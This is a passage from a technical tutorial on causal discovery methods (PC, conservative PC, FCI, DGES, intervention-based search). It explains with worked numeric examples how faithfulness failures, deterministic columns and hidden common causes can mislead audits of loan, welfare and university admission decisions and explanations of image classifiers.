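The direct effect is much easier to detect. If *U*₁ also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between group and score with income held fixed is about 0.08, and about 540 cases are enough to detect it half the time. But PC makes that comparison only if it keeps the link after the first round. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), Zhang and Spirtes suggest that social scientists who drop insignificant variables from a causal regression are assuming something like "small correlation means small effect". Here the direct effect is four times the overall gap, and a more careful lender could make that ratio arbitrarily large.

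For any lender whose effects do not cancel exactly, PC's chance of error goes to zero as records accumulate, a property called *pointwise consistency*. *Uniform consistency* is stronger because it requires, for any acceptable error rate, a single sample size that is large enough for every lender that meets the assumptions. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that no method of finding the Markov equivalence class is uniformly consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness alone. However large the sample, there is a lender whose effects cancel too closely for the method to detect them. An auditor therefore cannot put an upper limit on the chance that PC has missed direct discrimination without assuming something about how closely effects can cancel.

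*Strong faithfulness* is one such assumption. It requires every correlation or partial correlation to exceed a chosen threshold *λ* in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. Zhang and Spirtes proved that under this assumption PC-style procedures are uniformly consistent for Gaussian data without hidden common causes, however small *λ* is.

*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) investigates how often strong faithfulness fails in randomly generated linear models with effects spread evenly between −1 and 1. The right-hand column gives the paper's approximate results for ten variables with an average of two links each, and the middle column repeats the calculation above.

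| Threshold *λ* | Cases needed to detect a correlation of this size half the time | Models that violate strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 384 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | 38,416 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 3,841,600 | 70% |

A model counts as a violation if even one of its many partial correlations is too small, so these figures are not error rates for individual arrows. Some of the small correlations come from weak effects, which an auditor may not mind missing. But Uhler and colleagues found that excluding weak effects reduced violations in sparse graphs and made little difference in dense ones, where effects have more ways to cancel.

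The lower bound that Uhler and colleagues prove depends heavily on the shape of the graph. With ten variables and *λ* = 0.01, it is about 9% for a tree, which has only one path between any two variables, and over 99.9% for a graph in which one variable affects eight others and all eight affect the tenth. Many decision datasets look more like the second graph, with a protected attribute that influences many features and a decision that depends on all of them.

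### Which failures an analyst can detect

Zhang and Spirtes show that if adjacency faithfulness holds, an analyst can test orientation faithfulness instead of assuming it. Suppose group influences whether people apply online or at a branch, and 10% of each group withdraw their applications. The bank approves half of the online applications, half of the branch applications and none of the withdrawn ones. The application's status (online, branch or withdrawn) affects approval, but group and approval are independent, both overall and with status held fixed.

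PC stops once it finds that group and approval are independent overall, and concludes that approval affects status. A variant called *conservative PC* also checks other sets that might separate group from approval, and finds that they are independent when status is held fixed too. If status were a collider, group and approval would be dependent when it was held fixed, and if it were not, they would be dependent overall. Conservative PC therefore leaves the directions undetermined. In simulations that Zhang and Spirtes describe, it was almost as fast as PC and more accurate, even when faithfulness held, because it also left directions undetermined when faithfulness nearly failed.

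Conservative PC does not help with the lender that equalises its scores. Group and score are dependent when income is fixed, so the algorithm finds no inconsistency and returns the same false collider.

Zhang and Spirtes also prove that, given the Markov condition and a true graph with no superfluous arrows, every undetectable failure of faithfulness involves a triangle, meaning three variables that are all directly linked to one another. Graphs with few links have few triangles, so they leave less room for such failures. But if group affects approval both directly and through income, as an auditor may suspect, the three variables form a triangle, and the result does not rule out an undetectable failure among them.

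An extra column can sometimes break the triangle. Suppose the lender's staff use some judgement to turn income into an affordability rating *R*, and the score depends on that rating instead of income. If the lender still equalises average scores, PC deletes the link between group and score and returns the chain *G* — *I* — *R* — *S*. The two ends of a faithful chain are dependent, but group and score are independent in the records. This contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not which link is missing. To find the contradiction, the auditor has to check the finished graph against independencies that PC has already used.

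### Weaker assumptions, time order and interventions

Several weaker assumptions can replace faithfulness. Marx and colleagues propose *2-adjacency faithfulness*, which permits links that show up only when the analyst considers two variables together. This is enough to detect the loan-matching rule. Under *frugality*, the analyst instead chooses the graph with the fewest links among those that satisfy the Markov condition. This also works for the matching rule, once time order has identified the common effect. For the lender, however, the analyst would choose PC's false two-link graph over the true three-link graph.

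*K-triangle-faithfulness* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014, *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*) roughly requires that correlations within a triangle are not too small relative to the direct effects. It allows uniform consistency without ruling out weak effects, but the estimator sometimes returns "undecidable". *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) extends the assumption beyond Gaussian data. A lender that equalises its scores closely enough violates this assumption as well.

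Time order is more useful for decision data. Uhler and colleagues point out that if the order of three variables is known, the problem of faithfulness does not arise, because the analyst can test each possible arrow directly. For a decision, the analyst has to test each earlier column against the decision while holding all the other earlier columns fixed. Giving PC the time order is not enough, as in the third bank's case.

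For the lender, this means comparing applicants with equal incomes, which reveals the 0.2. For the matching rule, it means comparing loan types among applicants with the same employment, which reveals the difference between 20% and 80%. The order among the earlier columns does not matter here. However, the procedure requires every common cause to be recorded, and with many columns, few comparable applicants may remain.

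Interventions can do the same job when the order is unknown. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, use them to find links as well as to direct them. Applied to the lender, their method would work like this:

1. Change each variable on its own and record what else changes. Changing group changes income, and changing income changes the score. Changing group leaves the score alone because the effects cancel, but the method still adds a possible arrow from group to score, since group affects something that affects the score.
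2. For each possible arrow, hold the other possible causes fixed and change the variable again. With income fixed, changing group changes the score by 0.2, so the arrow stays. If the lender made no adjustment, nothing would change and the arrow would go.

The intervention method assumes that if one variable affects another through a single arrow and no other route, changing the first produces a detectable change in the second. This must also hold after the researcher has fixed other variables. In a linear model, the assumption only requires that no single arrow's effect is too weak to detect. Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 links. When effects cancelled, two methods that rely on independence tests made about 15 to 19 errors per graph, while the intervention method recovered most of the structure.

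Mazaheri and colleagues assume no hidden common causes and acknowledge that such interventions are often impossible or unethical in social science. An auditor with access to the lender's software can find the 0.2 without causal discovery by changing the fields on a form.

The method would also miss the loan-matching rule. If everyone asked for a business loan, the overall approval rate would still be 50%, so the first step would find no effect and the second step would have no arrow to check.

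## Variables computed from other variables

Effects rarely cancel exactly unless somebody arranges it, but software computes many columns in decision records from other columns using exact formulas. These columns can violate faithfulness even when no effects cancel. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) points out that they often do, despite the argument that such violations have probability zero.

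### A debt-to-income ratio

Suppose a bank divides each applicant's debt by their income and approves the loan if the ratio *R* = *D*/*I* is below 0.4. Nothing else matters to the bank. The true graph has arrows from debt and income to the ratio, and one arrow from the ratio to approval. The file has 1,000 applicants:

| Debt | Income | Ratio | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $80,000 | 0.15 | 250 of 250 |
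| $12,000 | $40,000 | 0.30 | 250 of 250 |
| $24,000 | $80,000 | 0.30 | 250 of 250 |
| $24,000 | $40,000 | 0.60 | 0 of 250 |

PC goes through the file like this:

1. With nothing held fixed, debt and income are independent, so PC deletes *D*–*I*. The other five pairs are dependent.
2. PC holds one variable fixed. Applicants with the same ratio all get the same decision, whatever their debt or income, so PC deletes *D*–*A* and *I*–*A*. Both deletions are correct, since debt and income affect approval only through the ratio.
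3. PC holds debt and income fixed together. Applicants who match on both also have the same ratio. A constant is independent of everything, so PC deletes *R*–*A*.
4. PC directs the two remaining links and returns *D* → *R* ← *I*, with approval off on its own.

An analyst who trusted this graph would report that nothing in the file explains the approvals, although the ratio predicts every one of them.

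Some randomness in the decisions would not solve the problem, because the ratio would still have no noise of its own. If staff overrode the rule for a random tenth of applicants, approval would still be independent of debt and income given the ratio, and independent of the ratio given debt and income.

A better search would not help either, because no faithful causal graph exists. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves this for an average, its components and an effect of the average, and the ratio has the same structure. Any causal graph that implied both of the independencies above would also imply that approval is independent of debt, income and ratio taken together, which is false. The paper proposes replacing causal graphs with models in which every variable is a function of independent background factors.

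This mistake is easy to notice. PC's graph implies that approval is independent of debt, but the bank approves everyone with the lower debt and only half of those with the higher debt. The records of the lender that equalised its scores contained no such contradiction.

### A recommendation and a human reviewer

Now suppose the software only recommends a decision. The recommendation *M* is "approve" if the ratio is below 0.4 and "refuse" otherwise. A human reviewer follows it 90% of the time and departs from it at random, so the true graph is *R* → *M* → *A*. The auditor's file contains the ratio, the recommendation and the final decision:

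| Ratio | Recommendation | Approved by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Approve | 225 of 250 (90%) |
| 0.30 | Approve | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| 0.60 | Refuse | 25 of 250 (10%) |

PC correctly deletes *R*–*A* because the ratio makes no difference among applicants with the same recommendation. It also deletes *M*–*A*, because applicants with the same ratio all have the same recommendation, and PC treats this lack of variation as independence. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) describe the same double deletion in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, for any chain whose middle variable is an exact function of the first. The auditor would conclude that the recommendation has no influence on the reviewer, even though the reviewer relies only on the recommendation.

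If the reviewer also looked at the ratio, PC would keep *R*–*A* and still delete *M*–*A*. As long as the ratio is in the file, PC cannot find an effect of the recommendation, no matter how closely the reviewer follows it.

The records don't show whether the reviewer used the recommendation. A reviewer who never saw it, but applied the same threshold of 0.4 with the same error rate, would leave identical records. The two reviewers would behave differently only if someone changed the software.

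COMPAS data can have a similar problem, because the low, medium and high bands are computed from the score. In a file with both the score and the band, PC would delete any link between the band and the judge's decision, even if the judge looked only at the band.

### When an exact rule does no harm

Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues (2014) state in *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm* that faithfulness fails whenever a deterministic variable has an effect in the graph, as the ratio and the recommendation both do. An automated decision in the last column has no effect in the graph, so an exact rule for it does not normally cause this failure if its inputs are not functions of one another. PC and GES both recovered the first bank's rule, which was exact.

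Exclusive-or rules, such as the loan-matching rule earlier, are one exception, and Marx and colleagues list them as a separate way for links to disappear. Another exception is a decision that copies a single input. If a bank approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, the approval column is identical to the income column. Holding approval fixed then makes income constant, so PC deletes the link between group and income. Holding income fixed also makes approval constant, so PC deletes the link between group and approval. Income and approval stay linked, but group is connected to neither, even though the bank approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

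### Columns to look for

The Tetrad manual's *PCD* page, which documents a variant of PC for exact relations, mentions sums, averages, ratios, percentages and codes for categories. In decision records, these are likely forms:

- **Scores with score bands**, or a score next to the recommendation computed from it.
- **Totals with their components**, such as total debt next to mortgage and card debt.
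- **The same quantity twice**, such as income before and after an adjustment for inflation.
- **Labels with fixed attributes**, such as a branch's name and its region.
- **One-hot codes**, which turn a category into several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is "yes" for each applicant.

One-hot codes are easy to overlook because the analyst often creates them while preparing the data. If employment becomes three columns for salaried, self-employed and unemployed, any two of them determine the third. PC can then delete the links from all three to approval, one after another, and the analyst would conclude that employment does not matter. A single column with three values avoids this, as long as the independence test can handle categories.

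Mabrouk and colleagues detect exact relations with conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain *X* remains once *Z* is known:

*H*(*X* | *Z*) = −Σ P(*x*, *z*) log P(*x* | *z*)

It is zero exactly when *Z* determines *X*. In a small file it can also be zero by accident. If the analyst holds so many columns fixed that each combination of values occurs only once, every other column will look determined. The lender's documentation, if an auditor can get it, is a more reliable guide to which columns are computed from others.

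### Dropping redundant columns

The simplest remedy is to remove columns until none is a function of the rest. Without the ratio, the bank's file has debt, income and approval, and PC returns *D* → *A* ← *I*. That graph is correct for those columns, and applicants can learn from it that both debt and income matter, but not that the bank looks only at the ratio. Removing debt and income instead would keep the bank's criterion but leave out the two variables an applicant could change.

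Removing a computed variable can also make the tests much weaker. Mabrouk and colleagues consider a yes-or-no variable computed from *k* others, whose effect also depends on *r* further variables. Testing for the effect takes a table of 2^(*r*+2) cells with the computed variable and 2^(*k*+*r*+1) cells without it. For *k* = 10 and *r* = 2, removing the variable increases the table from 16 cells to 8,192, which is far too many for 1,000 records.

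In the reviewer's case, dropping a column does not show whether the recommendation influenced the decision. An auditor who drops the recommendation cannot say anything about its influence. If the auditor drops the ratio instead, PC links the recommendation to the decision, but it would do the same if the reviewer had ignored the recommendation and read the ratio.

Günther and colleagues keep the redundant column but add it later. In their method, a label for each dataset determines every attribute that is constant within that dataset. They first search for effects of the attributes without the label, then add the label to see whether it explains anything more. An auditor could similarly test a branch's region before adding its name, but any link from the name would only represent unrecorded differences between branches.

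### Skipping tests that carry no information

*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 1988) extended d-separation to exact functions. Under the extended rule, now usually called D-separation with a capital D, a path is also blocked if the variables held fixed determine any variable on it. Debt and income determine the ratio, so holding them fixed blocks the path from ratio to approval. The independence that caused PC's error therefore follows from the true graph under this rule. However, the rule uses functions only in the direction from causes to effects, so it does not account for the fact that the ratio and income together also determine debt.

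D-separation is a criterion for reading independencies off a known graph. Mabrouk and colleagues note that substituting it for d-separation does not make the graph easier to learn. However, it does give a search algorithm a reason to skip some tests. If the columns held fixed determine one of the two variables under test, the two are guaranteed to be independent given those columns, whether or not they are linked. Several variants of PC use this idea, including PCD and the first stage of Mabrouk and colleagues' algorithm.

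The algorithm can recover the true graph for the bank whose staff override a tenth of decisions just by skipping the test in step 3. If nobody overrides the rule, the ratio also determines approval, so the algorithm would skip the tests in step 2 as well and leave debt and income directly linked to approval. Mabrouk and colleagues add further rules to remove such surplus links.

With the reviewer's three columns, the skipping rule always keeps the link between recommendation and decision, even if the reviewer never sees the recommendation. Plain PC always deletes that link, so neither method's result is evidence about the reviewer.

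### Choosing the simplest relation

Lemeire, Meganck and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring the Causal Decomposition under the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, accept that independence tests cannot decide such cases. They call two sets of variables *information equivalent* for a target if each is associated with the target, but neither adds information about it once the other is known. The ratio and the recommendation are information equivalent for the reviewer's decision. Their algorithm keeps both candidate links, then chooses the variable whose relation to the target has the shortest description. This assumes that relations do not become simpler further along a causal path.

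They tested the choice on 100 simulated datasets with 15 variables each, assuming every independence test was correct. The choice was correct 86% of the time when the relations were polynomials of varying degree, and 51% of the time when they were only squares and square roots, which often undo each other. The method also cannot separate columns that differ only in their units, such as income in dollars and income in thousands of dollars.

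In the reviewer's file, the recommendation gives a simpler rule than the ratio because it has two values and the ratio has three. A reviewer who follows the software and one who applies a personal threshold to the ratio produce the same file, so choosing the simpler rule is correct only for the reviewer who follows the software.

### Scoring graphs instead of testing links

Score-based search handles the ratio better. Modeling approval takes three probabilities if its only cause is the ratio and four if its causes are debt and income. Both versions predict every decision, but the ratio version uses one fewer probability, so its BIC score is better by 3.5 points, and GES returns the true graph for the 1,000 records.

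*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shows that an exhaustive search for the best score finds the right equivalence class in large samples if no other class satisfies the Markov condition with as few links. Exhaustive search is slow, so the paper's algorithm, DGES, limits it to the columns involved in exact relations and their neighbours. Before that search, DGES finds the smallest sets of columns with an exact relation, then runs a version of GES that ignores independencies caused by those relations.

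DGES has a guarantee for decisions that have some noise of their own. It requires that at least two columns in each exact relation have no direct effect on the decision. The ratio, debt and income form one such relation, and the condition holds if only the ratio directly affects approval. It would fail if the bank used both the ratio and income, because debt and income contain the same information as that pair. It also fails for the reviewer, where the relation has two columns and one affects the decision. The guarantee also requires that no common cause is missing from the file, and it does not cover the links inside an exact relation.

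Li and colleagues also ran the methods on 3,000 US census records with age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income. All the records came from one year, so the adjustment multiplied every income by the same number. PC linked the two income columns to each other and to nothing else. GES drew arrows from both of them to sex. DGES linked adjusted income to age and sex, and unadjusted income to occupation. DGES's graph is more plausible than PC's, but the two income columns contain the same information, so the data provide no basis for linking age to one and occupation to the other.

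Stronger assumptions about the equations also allow for missing common causes. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions for recovering a unique graph when all effects are linear. For each direct cause of a variable, the variable must have a source of variation that the cause lacks. The logarithm of the ratio meets this requirement because it equals log *D* − log *I*, so it has variation from income that log *D* lacks and variation from debt that log *I* lacks. The recommendation does not meet it, because all its variation comes from the ratio.

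### Breaking the formula

Interventions can supply the missing variation. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) presents a method that searches for the graph whose predictions carry over best from ordinary records to records made under interventions. The method does not strictly need faithfulness and can handle deterministic variables. Its guarantee requires a separate intervention on every variable and no hidden common causes.

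That is a lot to ask of a lender, and it is partly impossible for the debt-to-income ratio, because nobody can change an applicant's real ratio without changing their debt or income. An auditor with access to the software can overwrite the ratio field, but the applicant's real ratio stays the same.

The recommendation is easier to test, because it is a separate message that somebody can change. Suppose the software shows "refuse" for a random 50 of the 500 applicants with a ratio of 0.30. The reviewer who follows the recommendation would approve about 5 of them, and the reviewer who applies a personal threshold to the ratio would approve about 45. The auditor could run the test on copies of old files to avoid affecting real applicants.

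PC could then find the effect of the recommendation too, since the ratio no longer determines it. But the auditor would have to leave out any column recording which recommendations the software had altered. That column and the ratio would together determine the recommendation again, so PC would delete the link.

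## Causal sufficiency and hidden common causes

PC and GES assume causal sufficiency, which means that every variable that directly causes two or more of the recorded variables is also recorded. Decision records often violate this assumption because decision-makers see things that are not recorded.

Suppose a welfare office makes hardship payments. A caseworker interviews each of 2,400 applicants, finds that half of them are in severe need, and keeps no notes. The caseworker pays those in severe need if the office's fund has money that day, which it does half the time. Some applicants have a doctor's letter on file, but the caseworker never reads these letters. Half of the applicants have a regular doctor, whatever their need, and these doctors write a letter for every patient in severe need.

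The office pays 50% of applicants with a letter and 17% of those without. If an analyst runs PC on these two columns and imposes the time order, PC returns an arrow from letter to payment. But the letter has no effect on payment, so an adviser who trusted the arrow would send people to get a letter needlessly.

The missing interview causes this error only because need affects two recorded columns. If need affected nothing in the file except the payment, it would be part of the payment's noise term, and causal sufficiency would still hold.

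### How FCI searches

The FCI algorithm (short for Fast Causal Inference), also from Spirtes and colleagues, allows for any number of hidden common causes. It still needs the Markov condition and faithfulness, which, as *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) explains, carry over to graphs with hidden variables. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, describe five steps:

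1. FCI starts with every possible link and deletes links as PC does. Each end of a link has a circle, which means "undecided".
2. It marks colliders provisionally.
3. It tests the surviving links again, this time holding more distant variables fixed.
4. It resets all the marks to circles and looks for colliders again, because step 3 may have deleted links.
5. It applies orientation rules until none of them changes anything.

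PC doesn't need step 3 because, without hidden variables, it only has to search the neighbours of the two variables it is testing to find which variables to hold fixed. If some direct causes are hidden, the analyst may have to hold fixed a variable that has no link to either of the two. FCI finds candidates by following paths outwards from each variable, as long as every variable it passes through is a collider or forms a triangle with the variables before and after it on the path.

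This can take a long time, since a set of 30 candidates has over a billion subsets. Colombo and colleagues propose RFCI, which skips step 3 and does a few extra checks when it marks colliders. RFCI's arrowheads and tails are still correct in large samples, but it may keep links that FCI would delete. A link between group and decision is therefore weaker evidence in RFCI's output than in FCI's.

The main orientation rules, which *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) states formally, are these:

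- **Colliders.** In a chain of links *A*–*B*–*C* whose ends have no link, FCI identifies a collider at *B* as PC does and puts an arrowhead there on both links.
- **Non-colliders.** If *A* and *C* have no link, the link from *A* has an arrowhead at *B*, and *B* is not a collider, then *B* causes *C*.
- **No loops.** If *A* causes *B*, and *C* does not cause *B*, then *C* cannot cause *A* either. Any link between *A* and *C* gets an arrowhead at *C*.
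- **Longer paths.** On certain paths of at least four variables, FCI checks whether it needed a variable near one end to separate the two ends. If so, that variable causes its neighbour at the end of the path. If not, the two share a hidden common cause.

The original rules found every arrowhead that the independencies determine, but not every tail. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026), six later rules find the remaining tails.

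### How to read a PAG

FCI returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG). An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end. A tail means that it does, and a circle means that the independencies do not determine whether it does.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *X* → *Y* | *X* causes *Y*, directly or indirectly |
| *X* ↔ *Y* | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
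| *X* o→ *Y* | *Y* does not cause *X*; either *X* causes *Y*, or they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| *X* o–o *Y* | Either may cause the other, and they may share a hidden common cause |
| No link | Some set of recorded variables (possibly empty) makes them independent |

(PAGs can also have edges that indicate selection bias.)

*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out that when a plain arrow runs from *X* to *Y*, the two may also have a hidden common cause. The arrow may represent an indirect effect, even if every intermediate variable is recorded. An arrow from group to approval therefore does not establish direct discrimination, a problem that comes up again with the Berkeley data.

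For the lender that looked only at job and debt, PC returned a false arrow from income to approval. FCI would return income o→ approval ←o debt, which is correct, but an applicant couldn't learn from it whether a higher income would help.

### Four columns that settle the question

Other columns can sometimes reveal a hidden common cause. Suppose the welfare office's file also records whether each applicant has a regular doctor and whether the fund had money. Having a doctor is independent of payment, and the state of the fund is independent of both the doctor and the letter. FCI deletes those three links, finds one collider at the letter and another at the payment, and returns

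doctor o→ letter ↔ payment ←o fund

The two arrowheads between letter and payment mean that neither causes the other, so something unrecorded must affect both. Glymour and colleagues use the same structure to illustrate FCI. PC finds the same two colliders but cannot represent both in one graph, because a causal graph has no two-headed arrows. Colombo and colleagues note that no acyclic graph over the four recorded variables implies exactly these independencies.

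A second office has the same payment rates but no interviews. It uses a lottery to pay half of the applicants who have a letter and one sixth of those who don't. Half of the applicants with a regular doctor have recently been in hospital, and so have half of those without one. The file records these hospital stays. Doctors write letters for three quarters of the patients who have been in hospital and a quarter of the rest.

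| Applicants | Paid by first office | Paid by second office |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 300 of 600 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| No letter, regular doctor | 0 of 600 (0%) | 100 of 600 (17%) |
| No letter, no regular doctor | 300 of 1,200 (25%) | 200 of 1,200 (17%) |

In the second office, having a doctor makes no difference to payment once the letter is held fixed. That rules out a hidden common cause of letter and payment, because the letter would then be a collider between the doctor and the hidden cause, and holding it fixed would make doctor and payment dependent. This happens in the first office, where people who have a doctor but no letter cannot be in severe need. For the second office, FCI returns doctor o→ letter ←o hospital and letter → payment, and an applicant there would in fact benefit from a letter.

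Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, call this pattern a Y structure, after its shape. They explain why its stem, here the arrow from letter to payment, must be causal, with no hidden common cause of the two. The two arms keep their circles because a hidden common cause could account for either. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) notes that the result also requires that entry into the data did not depend on these variables.

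With only the letter and payment columns, the two offices have identical records. Given the time order, FCI would return letter o→ payment for both.

### Explaining a classifier with FCI

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2025) explains a neural network's image classifications in terms of features that people can name, such as wing shape. Any list of such features will probably leave out something the classifier responds to, so the authors use FCI instead of PC.

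The method needs the classifier's predictions but no access to the classifier itself:

1. Take images in which people have already labelled features they can name.
2. Record the classifier's prediction for each image.
3. Run FCI on the features and the predictions, with the single constraint that a prediction cannot cause a feature.
4. Read the edges at the prediction. A feature with a plain arrow is a cause, one with a circle and an arrowhead is a possible cause, and one with two arrowheads is not a cause.

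Sani and colleagues assume that the true label, such as the bird's species, influences the features, the features and some noise determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the prediction. They also assume that the noise terms are independent, the causal graph has no loops, and faithfulness holds. No recorded feature may be an exact function of the others.

They first tried the method on simulated images, where they knew the right answer. Each image could contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, a circle and a triangle. The true label made both kinds of bar more likely, and a vertical bar made a horizontal one more likely. Circles and horizontal bars each made triangles more likely. A neural network detected the shapes, and a logistic regression used its output to predict the label, with 77.89% accuracy on 20,000 images.

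The regression gave weights of 1.56 to horizontal bars and 1.28 to vertical bars, but less than 0.1 to circles and triangles. With an intercept of −1.83 and the usual cut-off of one half, the classifier predicts the label only when both bars are present, and circles and triangles never change the prediction.

Sani and colleagues then withheld the horizontal bar from FCI. FCI marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the prediction and drew triangle ↔ prediction. Both results are correct. The triangle is associated with the prediction only because the horizontal bar affects both, and the analyst can infer from the double-headed arrow that a relevant feature is missing.

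FCI could rule out the triangle because of the circle column, which plays the same role as the regular doctor in the first welfare office. The circle affects the triangle but is independent of the prediction, so the triangle must be a collider. Without the circle column, the triangle, the vertical bar and the prediction would all be linked to one another, and FCI would have marked the triangle as a possible cause too. The simulation shows that FCI can recognise an irrelevant feature if the data happen to include the right additional column.

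### Birds and X-rays

The bird experiment used a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. Sani and colleagues grouped species into nine classes such as gulls and sparrows, dropped the other species, and evened out the class sizes, which left 3,538 images. They merged the 312 attributes into 26, because with too many attributes some combinations of values would rarely or never occur. The classifier labeled 86.57% of the test images correctly.

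They ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples and counted how often it classified each attribute as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were classified this way most often, and they conclude that wing colour is not an important determinant.

The conclusion about wing colour is less secure. The merged attribute puts blue, yellow and red into one category, so a classifier that distinguished yellow wings from blue ones could still seem to ignore colour. The tests were also weak, which leads FCI to delete links, including true ones. FCI could hold up to four attributes fixed at once, and four attributes with five values each have 625 combinations, which leaves fewer than six images per combination on average.

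For the pneumonia experiment, Sani and colleagues used all 120 chest X-rays that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia in a large public dataset. They added 120 controls chosen at random from images whose radiology reports listed no findings. The features were seven findings that software had extracted from the reports: an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), fluid around the lung (effusion), infiltration, a mass, a nodule, and air around the lung (pneumothorax). The classifier labeled 41 of 55 test images correctly (74.55%). Across 100 bootstrap samples, the most stable possible causes of its prediction were atelectasis, infiltration and effusion. Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

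The choice of controls makes it less reassuring. Every control has the value 0 for all seven findings, so any image with a finding must be a pneumonia case. A classifier trained on these images can do well by detecting any sign of illness, even if it would mistake effusion from heart failure for pneumonia. The controls also make every finding correlate with the pneumonia label, whether or not pneumonia causes it. The three findings might have ranked highest only because they are common among sick patients.

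The controls also create associations among the findings. Suppose two findings each occur in 20% of the pneumonia cases, independently. In the full set of 240 images, each occurs in 10% and both occur together in 2%, twice the 1% expected if they were independent. FCI relies on whether variables like these are independent, which here depends on how the researchers chose the images.

Nobody knows which features either network uses, so FCI's results can't be checked against a known answer. Bootstrapping estimates how often FCI would repeat a result with similar data, but FCI would repeat a mistake that came from the choice of controls just as reliably. The stability figures also include "possible cause" edges, which are compatible with a feature having no effect. In the X-ray runs, the edges from the three main findings were sometimes plain arrows and sometimes only "possible cause" edges.

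An auditor with access to the classifier could get better evidence by changing the images. Sani and colleagues describe two cases. Researchers compared the same skin photographs with and without violet markings and found that the markings affected a commercial cancer detector. Users of a Google image-labelling service found that it labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun", and that the label changed when they crudely lightened the skin.

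### A Shapley value of zero

Two popular alternatives, LIME and SHAP, highlight the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. They can highlight a bird's wing, but they cannot tell whether its shape, pattern or colour mattered. Applying Shapley values to named features instead would avoid this, but Sani and colleagues show that an omitted feature can then distort the result. In their example, the prediction is

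*Ŷ* = *aZ*₁*Z*₃ + *bZ*₁ + *cZ*₂

The true label influences all three features, and *Z*₂ and *Z*₃ also influence *Z*₁. If the analyst leaves out *Z*₃, the Shapley value of *Z*₁ for a case with values *z*₁ and *z*₃ comes out as

(*z*₁ − E[*Z*₁])(*az*₃ + *b*)

For a case with average *Z*₁, this is zero. With *Z*₃ included, the correct value for the same case is −½*a* · Cov(*Z*₁, *Z*₃), which is −0.25 if *a* is 1 and the covariance is 0.5.

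A Shapley value of zero for one case never shows that changing the feature would have no effect, because the value measures how far the feature moved that prediction away from the average. If the prediction were *bZ*₁ + *cZ*₂, with nothing omitted, *Z*₁ would also have a Shapley value of zero for any case with an average value of *Z*₁, however large *b* was. The earlier example does show that leaving out a feature can change the Shapley values of the others, and the analyst cannot see this from the features that remain.

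### Berkeley admissions without the usual assumption

Most analyses of the Berkeley admissions data use Pearl's graph, described earlier, and assume no hidden common causes. If men and women have equal admission rates within each department, these analyses find no direct discrimination.

The statistician William Kruskal objected to this in an exchange with Peter Bickel, a co-author of the original study. He argued that an unrecorded factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) suggests technical skills as another such factor.

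Skills could hide discrimination. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply to a university with two departments, and half of each sex are strong in mathematics. Half of the men apply to engineering, regardless of their mathematical ability. Women apply to engineering only if they are strong in mathematics.

| Engineering applicants | Strong mathematics | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
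| Women admitted | 40 of 100 (40%) | None applied | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The department admits 40% of each sex, although it treats women much worse than equally strong men. If it had treated them equally, it would have admitted 60% of the women, and the usual analysis would have found discrimination against men.

FCI does not solve this problem. Suppose the other department admits 30% of all its applicants. Half of each sex applies to each department, so sex is independent of both department and admission. FCI would leave sex without any links and, with the time order, return department o→ admission, which allows for a hidden common cause such as mathematics. But the missing link between sex and admission would rule out direct discrimination, because faithfulness assumes that discrimination does not exactly offset the stronger mathematics of the women who applied to engineering. If engineering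 had treated the sexes equally, their admission rates would have differed, and FCI would have kept a link between sex and admission even though sex had no direct effect on admission.

Bhadane and colleagues do not assume faithfulness. They allow hidden common causes of department and admission, but none that involve sex, and no selection bias. If there is no direct discrimination either, sex is an *instrumental variable*: it affects admission only by way of the department. Pearl showed that this limits what the data can look like. For every department *d*,

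P(*d*, admitted | men) + P(*d*, rejected | women) ≤ 1

and the same holds with the sexes swapped. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Without direct discrimination, whether department *d* would admit an applicant doesn't depend on the applicant's sex.
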